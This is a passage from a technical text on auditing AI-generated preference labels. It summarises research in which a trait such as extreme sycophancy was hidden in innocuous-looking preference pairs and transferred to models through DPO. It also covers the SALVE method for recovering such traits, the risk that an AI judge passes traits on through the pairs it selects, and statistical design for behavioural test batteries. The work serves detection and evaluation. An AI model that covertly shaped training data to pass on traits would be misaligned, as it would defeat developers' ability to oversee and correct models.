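None of these descriptions would probably reveal a preference for certain letters in invented words. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the effect of training on the labels. Their method, SALVE, looks for a system prompt that makes a model behave as though it had been trained on the data. It first optimises a prompt made of numbers instead of words, then asks the model to put that prompt into words. A search keeps the sentences that give the lowest training loss.

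They tested it on preference data in which they had hidden a trait. They gave a small model a prompt describing the trait, such as extreme sycophancy in an assistant, and scored about 740,000 existing pairs by how much the prompt increased the model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one. They kept the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs. These pairs looked unrelated to the trait, but training on them with DPO increased the trait in five models, four of which were unrelated to the scoring model.

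For almost all of the five models, at least one of three SALVE runs recovered a prompt that revealed the trait. Randomly selected pairs almost always gave generic prompts. The recovered text can contain invented details, such as an unexplained warning about carbohydrates, so a developer should treat it as a hypothesis to test.

This result also matters when an AI judge chooses which pairs enter training, as in the LLM-jp-4 recipe. A judge could pass on a trait through the pairs it selects, even if people would agree with its label on every one.

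The selection method can also miss differences. When Blank and colleagues used it to choose the 25,000 most sycophantic pairs from the OLMo 3 data, training on them raised sycophancy by less than 3 percentage points more than training on random pairs, because the signal was spread too evenly for any subset to stand out. Hu and colleagues tested SALVE only on data sets with traits researchers had added, so it may not work as well on the faint differences between two ordinary label sources.

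### Designing a behavioural battery

The remaining option is to train policies on each source and test them on many behaviours, including ones unrelated to the labels. The tests might measure refusals, factual accuracy, giving in to objections, tone, political opinions and stated preferences. Earlier tests of the labels can suggest what to include, but the developer should fix the outcomes, questions and margins before seeing the policies' results. Kim and Choi classified their tests as primary, secondary or descriptive so that a chance finding in a minor analysis would not become the main result.

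For each outcome, it helps to record both probabilities and sampled answers. Probabilities can reveal smaller shifts, while sampled answers are what users see.

Each training run on human labels should have a partner on AI labels with the same starting weights, response pairs, training order and random seed. If the scores of paired runs have a correlation of 0.8, this design needs one-fifth as many runs as an unpaired one. The table uses Kim and Choi's approximation for the smallest effect that a test has an 80% chance of detecting, 2.8/√n, where n is the number of pairs of runs. This approximation is somewhat too low when n is very small.

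| Pairs of runs | Smallest detectable effect, in standard deviations | If paired differences have a standard deviation of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 points |
| 8 | 0.99 | 2.0 points |
| 16 | 0.70 | 1.4 points |
| 40 | 0.44 | 0.9 points |

An equivalence test needs a margin of about the same size to have 80% power when there is no true difference.

Researchers can add the same-source control to this design by training more pairs of runs in which both runs use human labels, each from a separate sample of annotators. The spread of the differences within these pairs on each outcome shows how large a gap can arise when the source stays the same.

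The developer also needs to check the battery against a difference it ought to detect, like the deliberately bad labeller in a non-inferiority test. The developer could reverse a few thousand labels on a particular kind of pair, train a model on the altered labels, and see whether the battery detects the change.

With 100 outcomes and no real differences, about five p-values will fall below 0.05 by chance. A developer searching for differences can use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Kim and Choi applied to their cells. It follows the same steps as the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction in the alternative annotator test but uses the looser limits (i/m) × 0.05.

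Outcomes are often related, however, and a single test of the whole battery can allow for that:

1. For each outcome, divide the average paired difference by its standard error, and record the largest value, ignoring its sign.
2. Choose some of the pairs of runs and reverse the sign of all their differences, as though their labels had come from the opposite sources.
3. Repeat this for every possible choice of pairs.
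4. The p-value is the share of choices in which the largest value is at least as large as the original.

With five pairs of runs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, so the test needs at least six.

As with the 13 groups in DICES-350, a claim of equivalence on every outcome needs no correction for multiple testing, but it is hard to establish. If each of 100 independent tests has 99% power, policies with no true differences will pass all of them only 37% of the time. Testing a shorter list of important outcomes, with enough runs for each, is usually more informative.

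No finite set of tests can cover all behaviour. If a developer tests 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and finds no harmful difference, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% at the 95% confidence level, or up to 1,000 conversations a day for a service that handles a million. This limit applies only to prompts like those in the sample and to differences that the developer's measures can detect. An AI labeller might diverge from people only when a prompt mentions a particular company or uses a rare language, and a random sample could easily contain no such prompt.
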